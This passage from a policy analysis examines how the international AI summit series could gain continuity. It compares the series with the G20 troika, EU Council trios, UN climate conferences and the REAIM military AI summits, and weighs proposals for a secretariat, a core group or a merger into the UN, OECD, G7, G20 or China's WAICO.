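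None of the objectors stayed away. According to the American account, reported by Asianet Newsable (2025), all 19 other members attended, and Poland was the only full guest. Dangor had said that a G20 without South Africa would be merely a meeting between the United States and some G20 countries, but the others evidently preferred that to no meeting. South Africa was also absent when finance ministers met in April 2026, according to the Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* (2026). At the end of October, The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) reported that South Africa was not on the list for the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December either.

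The South African review proposed a central online archive for G20 documents. Within weeks, according to Madhomu (2025), the United States had wiped the website South Africa used as host and replaced it with a picture of Trump. Much of the G20's record survives because the University of Toronto keeps copies.

The United States dropped almost all of South Africa's priorities just as abruptly. Those priorities came largely from the previous presidencies of Indonesia, India and Brazil, according to allAfrica's *Has the AU Successfully Taken Africa's G20 Baton From South Africa?* (2026). The troika preserved very little once the new chair disagreed with its predecessors. The G20 had looked like a forum with a multi-year programme for the previous four years, when all the chairs were developing countries that wanted much the same things. From 2023 to 2024 every member of the troika was one of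 these four countries, but they would probably have continued one another's work without it.

Many members had wanted a shorter agenda, and cutting it did not in itself break any rule. The G20 had 21 working groups in 2025, and 80 per cent of members were dissatisfied with the number that reported to the sherpas. The United States centred its presidency on four. The Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* credits the presidency with some results. Energy ministers agreed unanimously on four texts in September 2026, and another ministers' meeting produced a joint statement on emerging technologies. Finance and trade ministers still disagreed about important points despite the shorter agenda. The institute worries most that, without a troika, the G20 depends more on the preferences of whoever holds the chair.

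The rotation held up much better than the troika. Even during the dispute, the members confirmed Britain for 2027 and South Korea for 2028, which let South Africa turn to the next host. In October 2026 its ambassador in Washington said the country had moved on and was already talking to Britain about the next summit, according to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026).

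Whether the damage lasts depends largely on Britain. If it invites South Africa and revives the troika, 2026 may look like an exception. But any later chair can now point to a year in which a host excluded a member and the rest came anyway. *The US G20 Presidency*, from the South African research institute SAIIA, calls the ban a precedent for future presidencies. Seven governments acted together to suspend Russia in 2014, whereas in the G20 one government could overrule most of the others simply because it sent the invitations.

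### Rotation with a law behind it

The Council of the European Union, where national ministers negotiate and adopt EU laws, has a stronger form of troika. Its presidency changes every six months. Since 2009, EU rules have put member states into groups of three, and each group draws up a joint programme for its 18 months. Ireland, Lithuania and Greece share the programme that runs from July 2026 to December 2027. Each country still chooses its own priorities for its six months, when it chairs the ministers' meetings except those on foreign affairs.

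All three members of an EU presidency trio join at the start, so a later chair helps write the programme it will inherit, but in the G20 the next chair joins a troika whose agenda others have already set. The EU's rotation has also continued after a host withdrew. Britain was due to take over in July 2017 but gave up its turn after voting to leave the EU, and within weeks the other governments had moved Estonia forward by six months.

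The joint programme may contribute little to this. A General Secretariat of about 3,000 people prepares the Council's meetings and keeps its records, and the European Commission proposes the laws that fill most of the agenda. Work would continue from one presidency to the next even if the three governments never met. The programme also cannot restrain a determined chair. In July 2024, days after Hungary took over, its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, flew to Moscow to meet Vladimir Putin, which angered most other members. The Commission responded by sending officials instead of commissioners to Hungary's informal meetings, while ordinary lawmaking continued in Brussels.

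The UN climate conferences rotate among five regional groups: Africa, Asia and the Pacific, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western Europe with countries such as Australia and Canada. The region whose turn it is looks for a candidate, and the conference accepts the offer. The rotation guarantees that poorer regions are asked to host. Africa hosted in Egypt in 2022 and has its next turn in Ethiopia in 2027. The host presides over the talks and has a good deal of influence over their political priorities, but it has no say in who may attend, because every party to the convention has a seat.

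Even when it is a region's turn, its countries may not agree on a host. Russia opposed any EU member as host of the 2024 conference, and Armenia and Azerbaijan blocked each other. Azerbaijan was chosen only in December 2023, when Armenia withdrew its objection, and had eleven months to prepare. Australia and Türkiye competed to host the 2026 conference until the last days of the 2025 one, when they agreed that Türkiye would host in Antalya and Australia would lead the negotiations.

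If no country comes forward, the conference goes to Bonn, where the secretariat has its offices. The secretariat also makes it possible to move a conference at short notice. In October 2019, unrest in Santiago led Chile to cancel the conference it was about to host. Spain took over as host, and the talks opened in Madrid five weeks later, on the planned date, with Chile still presiding. Spain could prepare in that time because the participants, agenda and staff were already settled, so it had to supply little more than a place to meet.

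### The military AI summits

The closest parallel to the AI summit series is REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), another series of meetings. The Netherlands held the first in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before Bletchley Park, with South Korea as co-host. South Korea held the second in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain held the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Like the AI summits, the REAIM meetings have no treaty, no member list and no published rule for choosing hosts.

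The first handover was much like the one from France to India, with the co-host of one summit holding the next. But the Netherlands, which had run the first summit, stayed on as a co-host of the second in Seoul, together with Britain, Kenya and Singapore, so governments from several regions had a part in it.

REAIM has kept the same name and subject, military AI, throughout, unlike the AI summit series. Its summits produced a "Call to Action" in The Hague, a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul and "Pathways to Action" in A Coruña, with each later text building on the one before. Between summits, an expert commission that the Dutch government had set up wrote a report on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which adopted a resolution on it in December 2024. Much of this continuity comes from these two governments, which kept working on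 the subject after hosting their own summits.

A narrow subject and loyal former hosts can evidently keep a series on course, but they cannot make the main military powers endorse its texts. About 60 countries endorsed the first text, including the United States and China. A similar number endorsed the second, but China did not. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the third, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The texts had become more practical over time, which may have put some governments off, and American policy had also changed.

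### Members who expect a turn

The G7 and G20 have fixed members, and each member country knows that its turn to chair will come. A government that ignores its predecessor's work or humiliates a guest can expect the others to remember when it needs their help with its own summit. Neither REAIM nor the AI summit series can gain this advantage by adding a troika or a second chair.

This works better when a host's next turn comes soon. A G7 country chairs every seven years. The G20's first full cycle lasted from 2008 to 2025, so the United States may not chair again until the 2040s. Retaliation that far off is unlikely to have worried Trump. In the AI series, a host may never get another turn. The six hosts up to 2028 are all different governments, and none is assured of hosting again, so a host that drops its predecessor's promises does not risk a future turn it could have counted on.

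Fixed membership also protects a government that a host has shut out. South Africa was excluded from a year of meetings but remained a member, so it could complain to the other members and start preparing for the British summit. A government invited to one AI summit but not the next, as may have happened to Brazil at Seoul, has no such membership to rely on.

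## Would a secretariat, steering committee or troika help?

The fullest plan for giving the AI summits members, staff and rules is still the January 2025 memo by Velasco and colleagues. Its 30 authors include Yoshua Bengio, two Google DeepMind employees, five people from China-based organisations, and Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's preparations for Bletchley as the prime minister's adviser on AI. Not all of them agreed with every recommendation. The memo compares three or four options for each of five features of a summit series.

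| Feature | Options compared | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Fixed rotation; bidding; turns among regions; joint hosting | Regions take turns, core-group countries in the region bid, and the group decides two years ahead |
| Staff | The host's officials; a small team kept on across summits; an independent secretariat | A small, semi-permanent team beside the host's officials |
| Participants | The host's choice; membership by criteria; core members plus guests; every country | Two tracks, one for a core group and one open to many countries |
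| Agenda | Set by the host; parallel workstreams; three hosts planning together; a steering committee | A plan for several years, made by three hosts and a steering committee |
| Frequency | Yearly, with online work in between; about every six months; yearly, with an interim meeting | Yearly, with an interim meeting |

### Two tracks and a small team

In Track 1, a core group of leading AI states, joined by the largest AI companies, would deal with the governance of advanced AI. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would cover how AI can serve the public. The names are a little confusing because diplomats also use "Track 2" for informal talks among academics and former officials, as ITU does.

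Countries would qualify for Track 1 on criteria such as their AI capabilities, legal authority over companies that build leading models, pool of experts and AI regulation. Velasco and colleagues also listed computing power, with a question mark after it. They suggested 16 participants: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. Companies would take part as members or, if governments wanted to keep membership to themselves, as observers.

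When a region's turn came, its Track 1 countries could bid to host, and the core group would vote two years before the summit. The winner would form a troika with the previous and current hosts. A steering committee of Track 1 members would maintain the long-term plan and set the Track 1 agenda, and the host would set the Track 2 agenda. Between summits, ministers and technical experts from the core group would meet to check progress on earlier promises and prepare for the next one.

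One paper on the summits favours a small team over a full secretariat, because a secretariat would require long negotiations and secure funding. It also argues that an independent secretariat could come under the influence of whichever organisation housed it. A small team could grow later if the summits did.

The plan does not specify what majority a bid would need. Hosts would keep "final authority over their summit's deliverables", so a host could let the committee schedule a session on company safety frameworks and then publish nothing about it. The plan also combines a G20-style troika with an EU-style joint programme, which works only if governments know three hosts in advance.

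### What changed by July 2026

Ten of the original authors and four new ones updated the plan in July 2026. Velasco and colleagues credit the Paris and New Delhi summits with growing international engagement, and see the naming of hosts through 2028 as a further sign of momentum. But they think the informal structure still limits the series' long-term effect on policy. They argue that the next phase should concentrate on "institutional maturity", and again call for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and separate technical meetings.

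Their reasons for having two tracks have shifted. In 2025 they wanted the open track partly to answer critics who might see the summits as a small club of rich countries. By 2026 they were more worried about the other track, because the summits had opened up so much. They wanted to prevent public engagement from coming "at the expense of sustained work on frontier AI governance". Their summary does not mention bidding or regional rotation, perhaps because governments had found hosts without either.

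The 2025 memo also included a timetable, which governments have mostly missed. Within six months, they were to designate hosts for the next three summits and begin setting up a secretariat. The hosts of the three summits after Paris became known only after thirteen months, and no host has announced any shared staff. Standard handover procedures were due within a year, but no host has published any.

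### Other proposals, and the Swiss view

GovAI published proposals in the same month as the memo. Four of the five authors had also worked on the memo, so this is hardly independent support, but the proposals did add the useful idea of joint hosting. Dennis and colleagues thought a host might need to be home to frontier AI companies, which would exclude most countries, so they proposed that a leading AI state and another country run each summit together. They also wanted hosts chosen two summits ahead, as Britain had done at Bletchley.

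Joint hosting would bring technical expertise into every preparation team without requiring a vote or a member list. But the arrangement would depend on how many states count as "leading". If only the United States and China did, one of them would have to help run every summit. Velasco and colleagues also considered joint hosting, and warned that disagreement between co-hosts could end in deadlock.

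Writing separately for GovAI, Velasco stressed the summits' purpose over their structure. She thought the series would last only if it found a distinct niche, and that its widening scope had created overlap with other forums and limited continuity. A secretariat alone would not solve this problem, because permanent staff can remind a host of commitments made at earlier summits but cannot decide what the summits are for.

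Civil society groups have asked mainly for predictability. Hickok and colleagues point out that when nobody knows who will host or how the host will take advice, outside groups can only react, and they struggle to plan and raise money for their work. Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva*, written with the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, calls for clarity on how governments will choose future hosts and coordinate themes. It also suggests steering committees or working groups through which outsiders could help shape the agenda and draft the outcomes. The steering committee in the 2025 memo, by contrast, would consist of leading AI states.

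In May 2026 more than 65 people from five regions discussed the Geneva summit online. According to the Global Network Initiative, they wanted a public register of commitments with a named owner and deadline for each, reviews midway between summits, and some independent monitoring. They did not want a new bureaucracy. They drew partly on the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each other's human rights records. Such a register would have listed 27 governments and the EU as owners of the Seoul promise on risk thresholds, with the Paris summit as the deadline.

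Part of this work may happen anyway. In Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the coalition promised to track past and future summit commitments and hold regular calls to prepare advice for the Swiss hosts. Since its members include companies, it will have to show that it can judge them fairly. It also has no authority to ask a government for an explanation.

Among governments, Switzerland has expressed the clearest view. Officials from its communications office told the May meeting that they wanted continuity in the series' work and were considering how to institutionalise it without duplicating other forums, but they did not propose a model. Thomas Schneider, one of the two ambassadors preparing the summit, had told an audience in New Delhi that Switzerland would build on the outcomes of all four previous summits. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Schneider (2026) also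 argued that no single institution could govern AI, just as none governs engines, for which governments and industry have developed thousands of separate norms. That is a good argument against a world AI authority, but it does not apply to a small staff that keeps the summits' records, because they would have no governing role.

GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) recommends that, before the Geneva summit, the Swiss government set up a way to follow up on results. Several people who sent in written suggestions wanted a standing platform in Geneva. In August the Swiss Federal Council said it wanted partnerships and initiatives with "a lasting impact beyond the summit", but it did not say who would be responsible for them afterwards.

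### The 2025 rules applied to Geneva

Under the memo's rules, only Track 1 participants could bid to host a summit, and Switzerland was not among the 16 it suggested. If governments had adopted the rules and that list in January 2025, Switzerland could not have hosted the 2027 summit. It might have been added to the list, since concentration of expert talent was one of the criteria. Excluding it would have been odd, because the memo also recommends choosing "neutral venues" so that the major AI powers will attend.

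The Swiss would have missed the deadline as well. The Geneva summit opens on 21 June 2027, so the core group would have had to choose its host 24 months earlier, by 21 June 2025. The Swiss government first expressed its intention to host on 25 June 2025, four days too late. Parmelin confirmed Geneva as the location on 19 February 2026 in New Delhi, 16 months before the opening.

An earlier decision would have spared Swiss officials their long wait, but it might also have lost them the summit, because they used the wait to close the gap in their budget. Velasco and colleagues concede that bidding may favour well-resourced countries.

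The UAE could become the first host to satisfy both rules. It is on the list of 16, and it will have had two years' notice if its summit opens on or after 19 February 2028. This would be a coincidence, however, because the UAE was chosen without published criteria or a known vote.

Regional rotation would have changed less than one might expect. The hosts up to 2028 already alternate between Europe and Asia. The suggested core group has seven participants from Europe (counting the EU), seven from Asia and the Pacific, two from North America, and none from Africa or Latin America. A rotation limited to this group would have skipped Africa and Latin America, although the memo gives Africa as an example of a region that could take a turn and mentions geographical diversity as a factor in choosing members.

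The simplest solution would be to let governments outside Track 1 host. The core group could choose between bids from any government, which would have made Switzerland eligible. Alternatively, a core member could host jointly with a country from a region that has never had a summit. Kenya would be a plausible partner, since it belongs to the network of AI safety institutes and helped host the second military AI summit.

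The yearly schedule would have put the summit after New Delhi in about February 2027, four months before the date Switzerland chose, with an interim meeting in the second half of 2026. Switzerland, which waited until after New Delhi to plan its summit's content, would have found the earlier date hard to meet.

The rules would probably have helped more with the missing risk thresholds. All the suggested core members except China had endorsed the promise to develop them. The permanent staff would have had a record of the promise, and the core group could have discussed it at an interim meeting before Paris. France alone could not have kept it off the Track 1 agenda. But staff cannot make governments agree on when a risk becomes severe, and the American government changed three weeks before the summit. The most likely result would have been a public explanation of why there were no thresholds,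 which would have been an improvement.

### Who would pay, and where would the staff work?

The 2025 memo doesn't include a budget or staff numbers. As a rough illustration, five people at an assumed 200,000 francs each would cost 1 million francs a year, about a sixth of the current estimate for the main event in Geneva. Each of the 16 suggested participants would pay 62,500 francs if they split this equally. Governments are therefore more likely to disagree about who employs the staff than about the cost.

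The OECD seems the obvious host for a secretariat, since it already hosts the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that promotes responsible AI, and has long supported the G20. But China, India, Singapore and the UAE, a quarter of the suggested core group, are not OECD members. Velasco and colleagues mention China's absence as a reason some governments might not trust staff based there. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why a body China does not belong to should judge whether China has kept its promises.

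Britain's AI Security Institute has relevant experience, since it provides most of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. Making it responsible for the whole series would raise a similar problem, because its staff work for one participating government. They also specialise in advanced AI, and the recent summits have covered much more.

A small office in Geneva would be easier for most governments to accept. The Global Forum on Migration and Development, another informal series, already has a support unit there. Swiss officials worry about international organisations leaving the city, so they have reason to offer space and perhaps money. For the same reason, they might want to keep the office open even if it wasn't useful. A fixed term, with a review after two or three summits, would reduce that risk.

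The staff could also come from several governments. If the previous, current and next hosts each lent two officials for three years, the team would outlast any one summit, and no government would control it alone. This would resemble the mix of permanent and host-appointed staff in the 2025 memo, and it would need no treaty and little new money. The officials could keep records and send reminders, but they would find it hard to criticise the governments that lent them, because they would still depend on their own ministries for their next jobs.

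Company sponsorship would be a bad way to fund any of these options. A conference can take money from a technology company without much harm if the company has no influence on the agenda, but staff who check whether that company has published its safety framework need to be more independent of the company.

### Would leaders lose interest?

The objection given most weight in the 2025 paper is that more structure could weaken the political will the summits depend on. The New Delhi summit gives this some support. India designed it around its own priorities, and more than 20 heads of state attended, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

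But the visiting leaders in New Delhi had not controlled the agenda either. Under the new rules, only the host's leader would lose power at each summit, while leaders whose countries belonged to the steering committee would gain some influence. The real danger is that fewer governments would volunteer to host, and the series cannot exist without volunteers.

This danger depends on how much a host would have to give up. A troika would mostly advise the host, and permanent staff would save it work. A session on earlier promises would take perhaps an hour or two of a summit lasting several days, and it is hard to believe that Macron or Modi would have declined to host because of that. Giving a committee control of half the programme would ask more of a host, particularly a government that is paying for the event mainly to attract investment.

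Hosts might accept some limits if their successors had to report on the results of their work. Switzerland is free to ignore India's nine initiatives and guides, and the UAE will be free to ignore Switzerland's work when it takes over. The agreement would rest on trust, since a determined host could abandon it, as the United States abandoned the G20 troika in 2026. But a host that broke a published agreement would have to explain why, whereas a host can now drop its predecessor's work without anyone noticing.

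### Would the core group be a club?

The suggested core group would have 16 members: the inner group from the Seoul leaders' session plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the UAE. Half of them take part in the G7. All 16 were at Bletchley, but the group leaves out 13 other countries that attended, including all three from Africa and both from Latin America.

Participants in the Swiss consultation did not want Geneva to become a "closed club", according to GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace. Hickok and colleagues would probably object to the separate tracks themselves, because they oppose keeping civil society apart from the decision-makers. The 2025 memo defends smaller groups on the grounds that they get more done and that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with wider AI questions.

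That reply is convincing enough for agreements on how to test the most capable models. But under the two-track plan, the richer countries would mostly decide about risks while the others discussed benefits. A cyberattack or an epidemic made possible by AI would not be confined to the countries in Track 1. Governments that had no part in setting a risk threshold would also have little reason to defend it.

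A few rotating seats for each region would help, and so would published criteria that a country could work towards meeting. Velasco and colleagues do propose reviewing the criteria periodically. The International AI Safety Report also offers a precedent, since its advisory panel has included nominees from Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Experts from these countries have been commenting on drafts about advanced AI since 2024, so it would be odd to consider their governments unqualified to discuss the findings.

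The list also mixes two kinds of group. The inner group at Bletchley and Seoul relied on existing security ties and left China out. With China in Track 1, the group would represent far more of the world's AI development, but its members would share sensitive information less freely. It could still discuss risk thresholds or how to report serious incidents. Joint testing would probably have to stay with the network of safety institutes, which does not include China.

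### Would the United States and China join?

Dennis and colleagues thought the series would become "a largely empty exercise" without the United States and China. They also wrote that, apart from the UN, the series was the only international AI forum in which China saw itself as a founding member. China might well see less value in the series if others wrote most of its new rules.

The present American government seems unlikely to support a standing committee. Before the Paris summit, it insisted that the joint statement not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations, according to RUSI, citing The Times. It refused to endorse the text anyway. A committee with a multi-year plan would also be the sort of structure it cut back when it chaired the G20.

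American officials have been more willing to take part in technical work, such as the work of the network of safety institutes. Of the plan's parts, Washington would therefore be most likely to accept the interim technical meetings, especially if they dealt with measuring what models can do.

China has other options, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes its ambitions to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance. The suggested core group would give China little reason to change course. The United States, its treaty allies and the EU would hold 12 of the 16 seats, and China, India, Singapore and the UAE would hold the other four. If the group decided by majority vote, China could expect to lose whenever those 12 members agreed, although Paris showed that they do not always agree. A consensus rule would protect China, but it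 would also let any member block a decision.

Support for the plan among Chinese experts is also less visible than it was. Five people from China-based organisations co-wrote the 2025 memo, but none of them is among the update's 14 authors. The reason may be ordinary, such as a lack of time, but a plan that depends on Chinese participation would be more persuasive with their names on it.

These difficulties are a reason not to begin with formal membership. If the series had only a troika and a few borrowed staff, a government could choose whether to attend the summit and answer the staff's questions without first deciding whether to become a member.

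### What two or three hosts could start alone

Much of the plan does not need the agreement of 16 governments, let alone the 90 that endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

| Proposal | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|
| Public register of earlier promises | The current host |
| Handover file for the next host | The current host |
| Troika | India, Switzerland and the UAE |
| Two years' notice of the next host | The current host and a volunteer |
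| Technical meeting between summits | The governments that attend |
| Small shared team | The governments that pay for it or lend staff |
| Vote between rival bids | Every government with a vote, and the candidates |
| Steering committee with power over the agenda | Its members and each later host |
| Two tracks with a fixed core group | The core members and, in practice, many of those left out |

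India, Switzerland and the UAE are the obvious governments to start a troika. Swiss officials worked with India before the New Delhi summit and expect to work with the UAE on the Geneva summit, so much of the contact a troika needs already exists. The three governments would have to give it regular tasks, such as a meeting after each summit, and publish what they agreed. Otherwise it would add little to the private conversations officials already have.

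Switzerland could begin the register without asking anyone, because the promises are in published texts. It would need other governments' consent only if it wanted to grade them. Before the Geneva summit, it could write to the endorsers of each text and publish their replies, along with a list of those who did not answer. A few junior officials could do the work, and the UAE could take it over in 2027.

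The options in the later rows of the table are harder because someone has to decide which governments belong. A vote on hosts requires a list of voters, and any list will offend some of the governments left off it. Participants in the Swiss consultation drew a similar distinction between policy subjects on which willing governments could go ahead and those, such as military AI, on which progress depended on the major powers. Those who want a formal core group might do better to wait until a few technical meetings have shown which governments attend and do the work.

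Choosing the 2029 host would be an early test. Japan has expressed interest in hosting a future summit, according to the Swiss officials at the May meeting. But it would follow the UAE as the second Asian host in a row, and no African or Latin American country would have hosted. If the hosts announced their choice in Geneva in June 2027, the winner would have two years to prepare for a summit in June 2029. The Swiss and Emirati governments could publish a call for candidates before the Geneva summit, with a closing date and selection criteria.

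## Should the series be merged into another forum, or ended?

Governments could also move the series' work to a forum that already has members and staff, or stop holding the summits.

A forum that might take over the series should be judged mainly on whether the United States, China and the leading AI companies would all take part. According to Brookings, the UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. A forum that lacks any of these participants can still do useful work, but it can't settle much about how developers build and test the most advanced systems. The New Delhi summit included them all, as both governments endorsed its declaration and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended.

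| Forum | Members | United States and China | Leading AI companies | Staff | Work on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | None; 90 countries endorsed the latest declaration | Both endorsed it | Chief executives came to New Delhi | Each host's officials | Model testing and company safety frameworks, in 2023 and 2024 |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Both spoke at the first session | Took part beside other outside groups | Joint secretariat of UN offices | Yearly report by a scientific panel |
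| OECD, with the Global Partnership on AI | 44 when the two merged | United States only | Give advice and answer questionnaires | Permanent | Collects company reports for the G7 |
| G7 | 7 countries and the EU | United States only | Executives came to a lunch in 2026 | The chair's officials | Code of conduct for developers |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Both | Mostly in a separate business forum | The chair's officials | General AI principles |
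| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding signatories | China only | Role unclear | Planned seat in Shanghai | Too new to have a record |

### The UN Global Dialogue

UN members agreed in September 2024 to start the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as part of the Global Digital Compact. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out its rules. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN conference. It covers only non-military AI. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary.

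The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, and more than 1,000 outside organisations. Brookings wrote that all 193 member states took part, but the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists delegations from 163 countries. That is still about 45 more countries than attended the New Delhi summit.

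China and the United States differ sharply on the UN's role. Jia Guide, China's ambassador in Geneva, told the session that governments should uphold the UN as "the main channel", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The US government had let the Dialogue's founding resolution pass by consensus, but a month later it spoke out at the UN against international oversight of AI. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* quotes a State Department spokesperson who wanted approaches that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Washington sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke in Geneva about adoption and economic growth. A merger with the Dialogue would keep the United States represented, but probably at a low level.

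The Dialogue is also likely to give advanced AI less time than a willing summit host would. The organisers received over 1,500 written submissions before the first session. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, which means helping countries that lack skills, computing power and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. None of these deals specifically with the most capable systems.

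The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does most of the UN's work on advanced AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. An ITU presentation lists Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, among the members, so companies from both leading countries have some presence. The panel's first report found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The panel could brief a summit well, but somebody else would have to decide what to do.

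The Dialogue has more staff than the summit series, but few of its own. Its joint secretariat draws on the UN Secretary-General's office, ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office, according to Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 puts Geneva at centre* (2026). The General Assembly asked for this support "within existing resources" and invited governments, companies and foundations to contribute money.

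The Dialogue also has no assured future. Its second session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The General Assembly may then decide whether to continue it when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. If governments agreed in Geneva in June 2027 to merge the summits into the Dialogue, they would be choosing a forum that might not meet again. António Guterres, the Secretary-General who championed the Dialogue, leaves office at the end of 2026, which adds to the uncertainty.

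The fullest argument for UN leadership comes from Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a paper from New York University. They accept that the G7 and the OECD can move faster on technical standards, but they think rules made by clubs or markets will reflect the power of the few countries and companies that control the technology. They want the Dialogue to produce a Global AI Governance Roadmap with six annexes, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models. That annex would take over one of the summit series' most distinctive subjects, though they do not propose closing the series.

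Their point about representation is a good one. They cite a 2024 report's count of 118 countries outside the existing international AI initiatives, though that number must have fallen since the New Delhi summit. It is harder to see how the Dialogue would negotiate the Roadmap, because governments designed it as a place to exchange views. The closest its mandate comes to negotiation is requiring the 2027 co-chairs to consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. An evaluation framework would require far more detailed agreement than that.

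### The OECD's merger with the Global Partnership on AI

The best precedent for a merger is the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), created mainly by France and Canada. It began in June 2020 with 15 members, including the United States, India and the EU, and had research centres in Paris and Montreal. Ministers met every year, while experts worked on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. In July 2024 GPAI, then with 29 members, merged with the OECD's AI programme. The new partnership kept GPAI's name and had 44 members. Countries outside the OECD, such as India and Brazil, take part on equal terms.

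GPAI's merger with the OECD was much easier than one involving the summits would be. The OECD had housed GPAI's secretariat from the start, and most of GPAI's members already belonged to the OECD. GPAI also had a council of ministers that could approve the change, whereas the AI summits have no such body. Switzerland could hold its own summit jointly with the OECD, but it could not commit the UAE to doing the same in 2028.

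Merging the summits into the OECD would give them permanent staff, a good archive and a large supply of data on AI policy, but they would lose China, which belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI. Chinese officials might accept invitations as guests, as they did at Bletchley Park, but they would be guests of an organisation whose members had already written its AI principles.

GPAI's history also shows that a forum needs more than members and staff to attract leaders. Britain was a founding member, yet in 2023 it started a new series of meetings instead of taking its concerns about frontier AI to GPAI. It probably did so partly because it wanted China to attend, and partly because a prime minister gets more attention for launching a summit than for speaking at an existing conference of ministers and experts.

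### The G7 and the G20

The G7 has done more on advanced AI than any other forum in the table apart from the summits. In October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, it published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code was part of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started as that year's chair. Since 2025, companies have been able to report how they follow the code in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers.

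This reporting framework would be a sensible place for the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul. The OECD already has staff who collect the reports, and companies can update them without waiting for a summit. The three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul promise might not want to report to the G7. So far that would be a small loss, since none of the three had published a framework by the end of 2025, but it would matter more if Chinese companies became more willing to publish.

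The G7 has become a stronger rival to the summit series since June 2026, when it brought executives and leaders together at its summit in Évian. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral AI, as well as several start-ups, which Brookings called unprecedented. Before the Paris summit, Velasco had argued that a forum like the G7 could not have produced the Seoul commitments, in large part because it did not include companies.

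Getting executives to attend is only the first step, however. According to Brookings, they discussed regulation, networks and infrastructure with the leaders over a working lunch. The G7 adopted nine declarations at Évian, including one on protecting children online. Its leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in their texts, although the reporting framework had been updated only a month earlier. OECD staff do the work, so it can continue without the leaders' attention, but the omission is a poor sign for anyone hoping that the G7 would give the summits' unfinished business more prominence.

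The other problem is that China is not in the G7. France invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt to Évian as partner countries, and a future chair could in theory invite China. The United States chairs the G7 in 2027, which makes an invitation unlikely soon.

The G20 is the only one of the older clubs that includes both the United States and China. In 2019 its leaders, including China's, welcomed AI principles drawn from those of the OECD, which China had not joined. The next two chairs are also promising, because Britain (2027) and South Korea (2028) were the first two governments to host AI summits. If they wanted to bring risk thresholds or model testing into the G20, they would have two consecutive years to try.

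Moving the whole series to the G20 would be a mistake. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block a text that either can now decline to sign. Companies mostly contribute through a separate business forum, which makes it harder to get promises from them directly. Many G20 members already think its agenda is too long, and Switzerland, the UAE and Singapore would not have seats of their own. A narrow discussion between the United States and China at the G20, however, would not require the summits to close.

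### China's new organisation

In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described WAICO as a platform for cooperation on innovation and shared development, with a planned headquarters in Shanghai.

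WAICO could in time have the founding agreement, members and permanent home that the summit series lacks. China says all countries are welcome to join. The chair's statement from the conference that followed the signing backed the new organisation and called for stronger safeguards on frontier models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026).

But the organisation has no Western members. Participants in a discussion that Brookings held a week after the signing said that few African countries had joined either, and saw the launch as more of "an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The participants were anonymous, so readers can't judge whether they had an interest in playing down the launch. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that around 80 countries and international organisations sent senior representatives to the meeting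 in Shanghai, which suggests that many governments wanted to hear China's plans without signing up to them.

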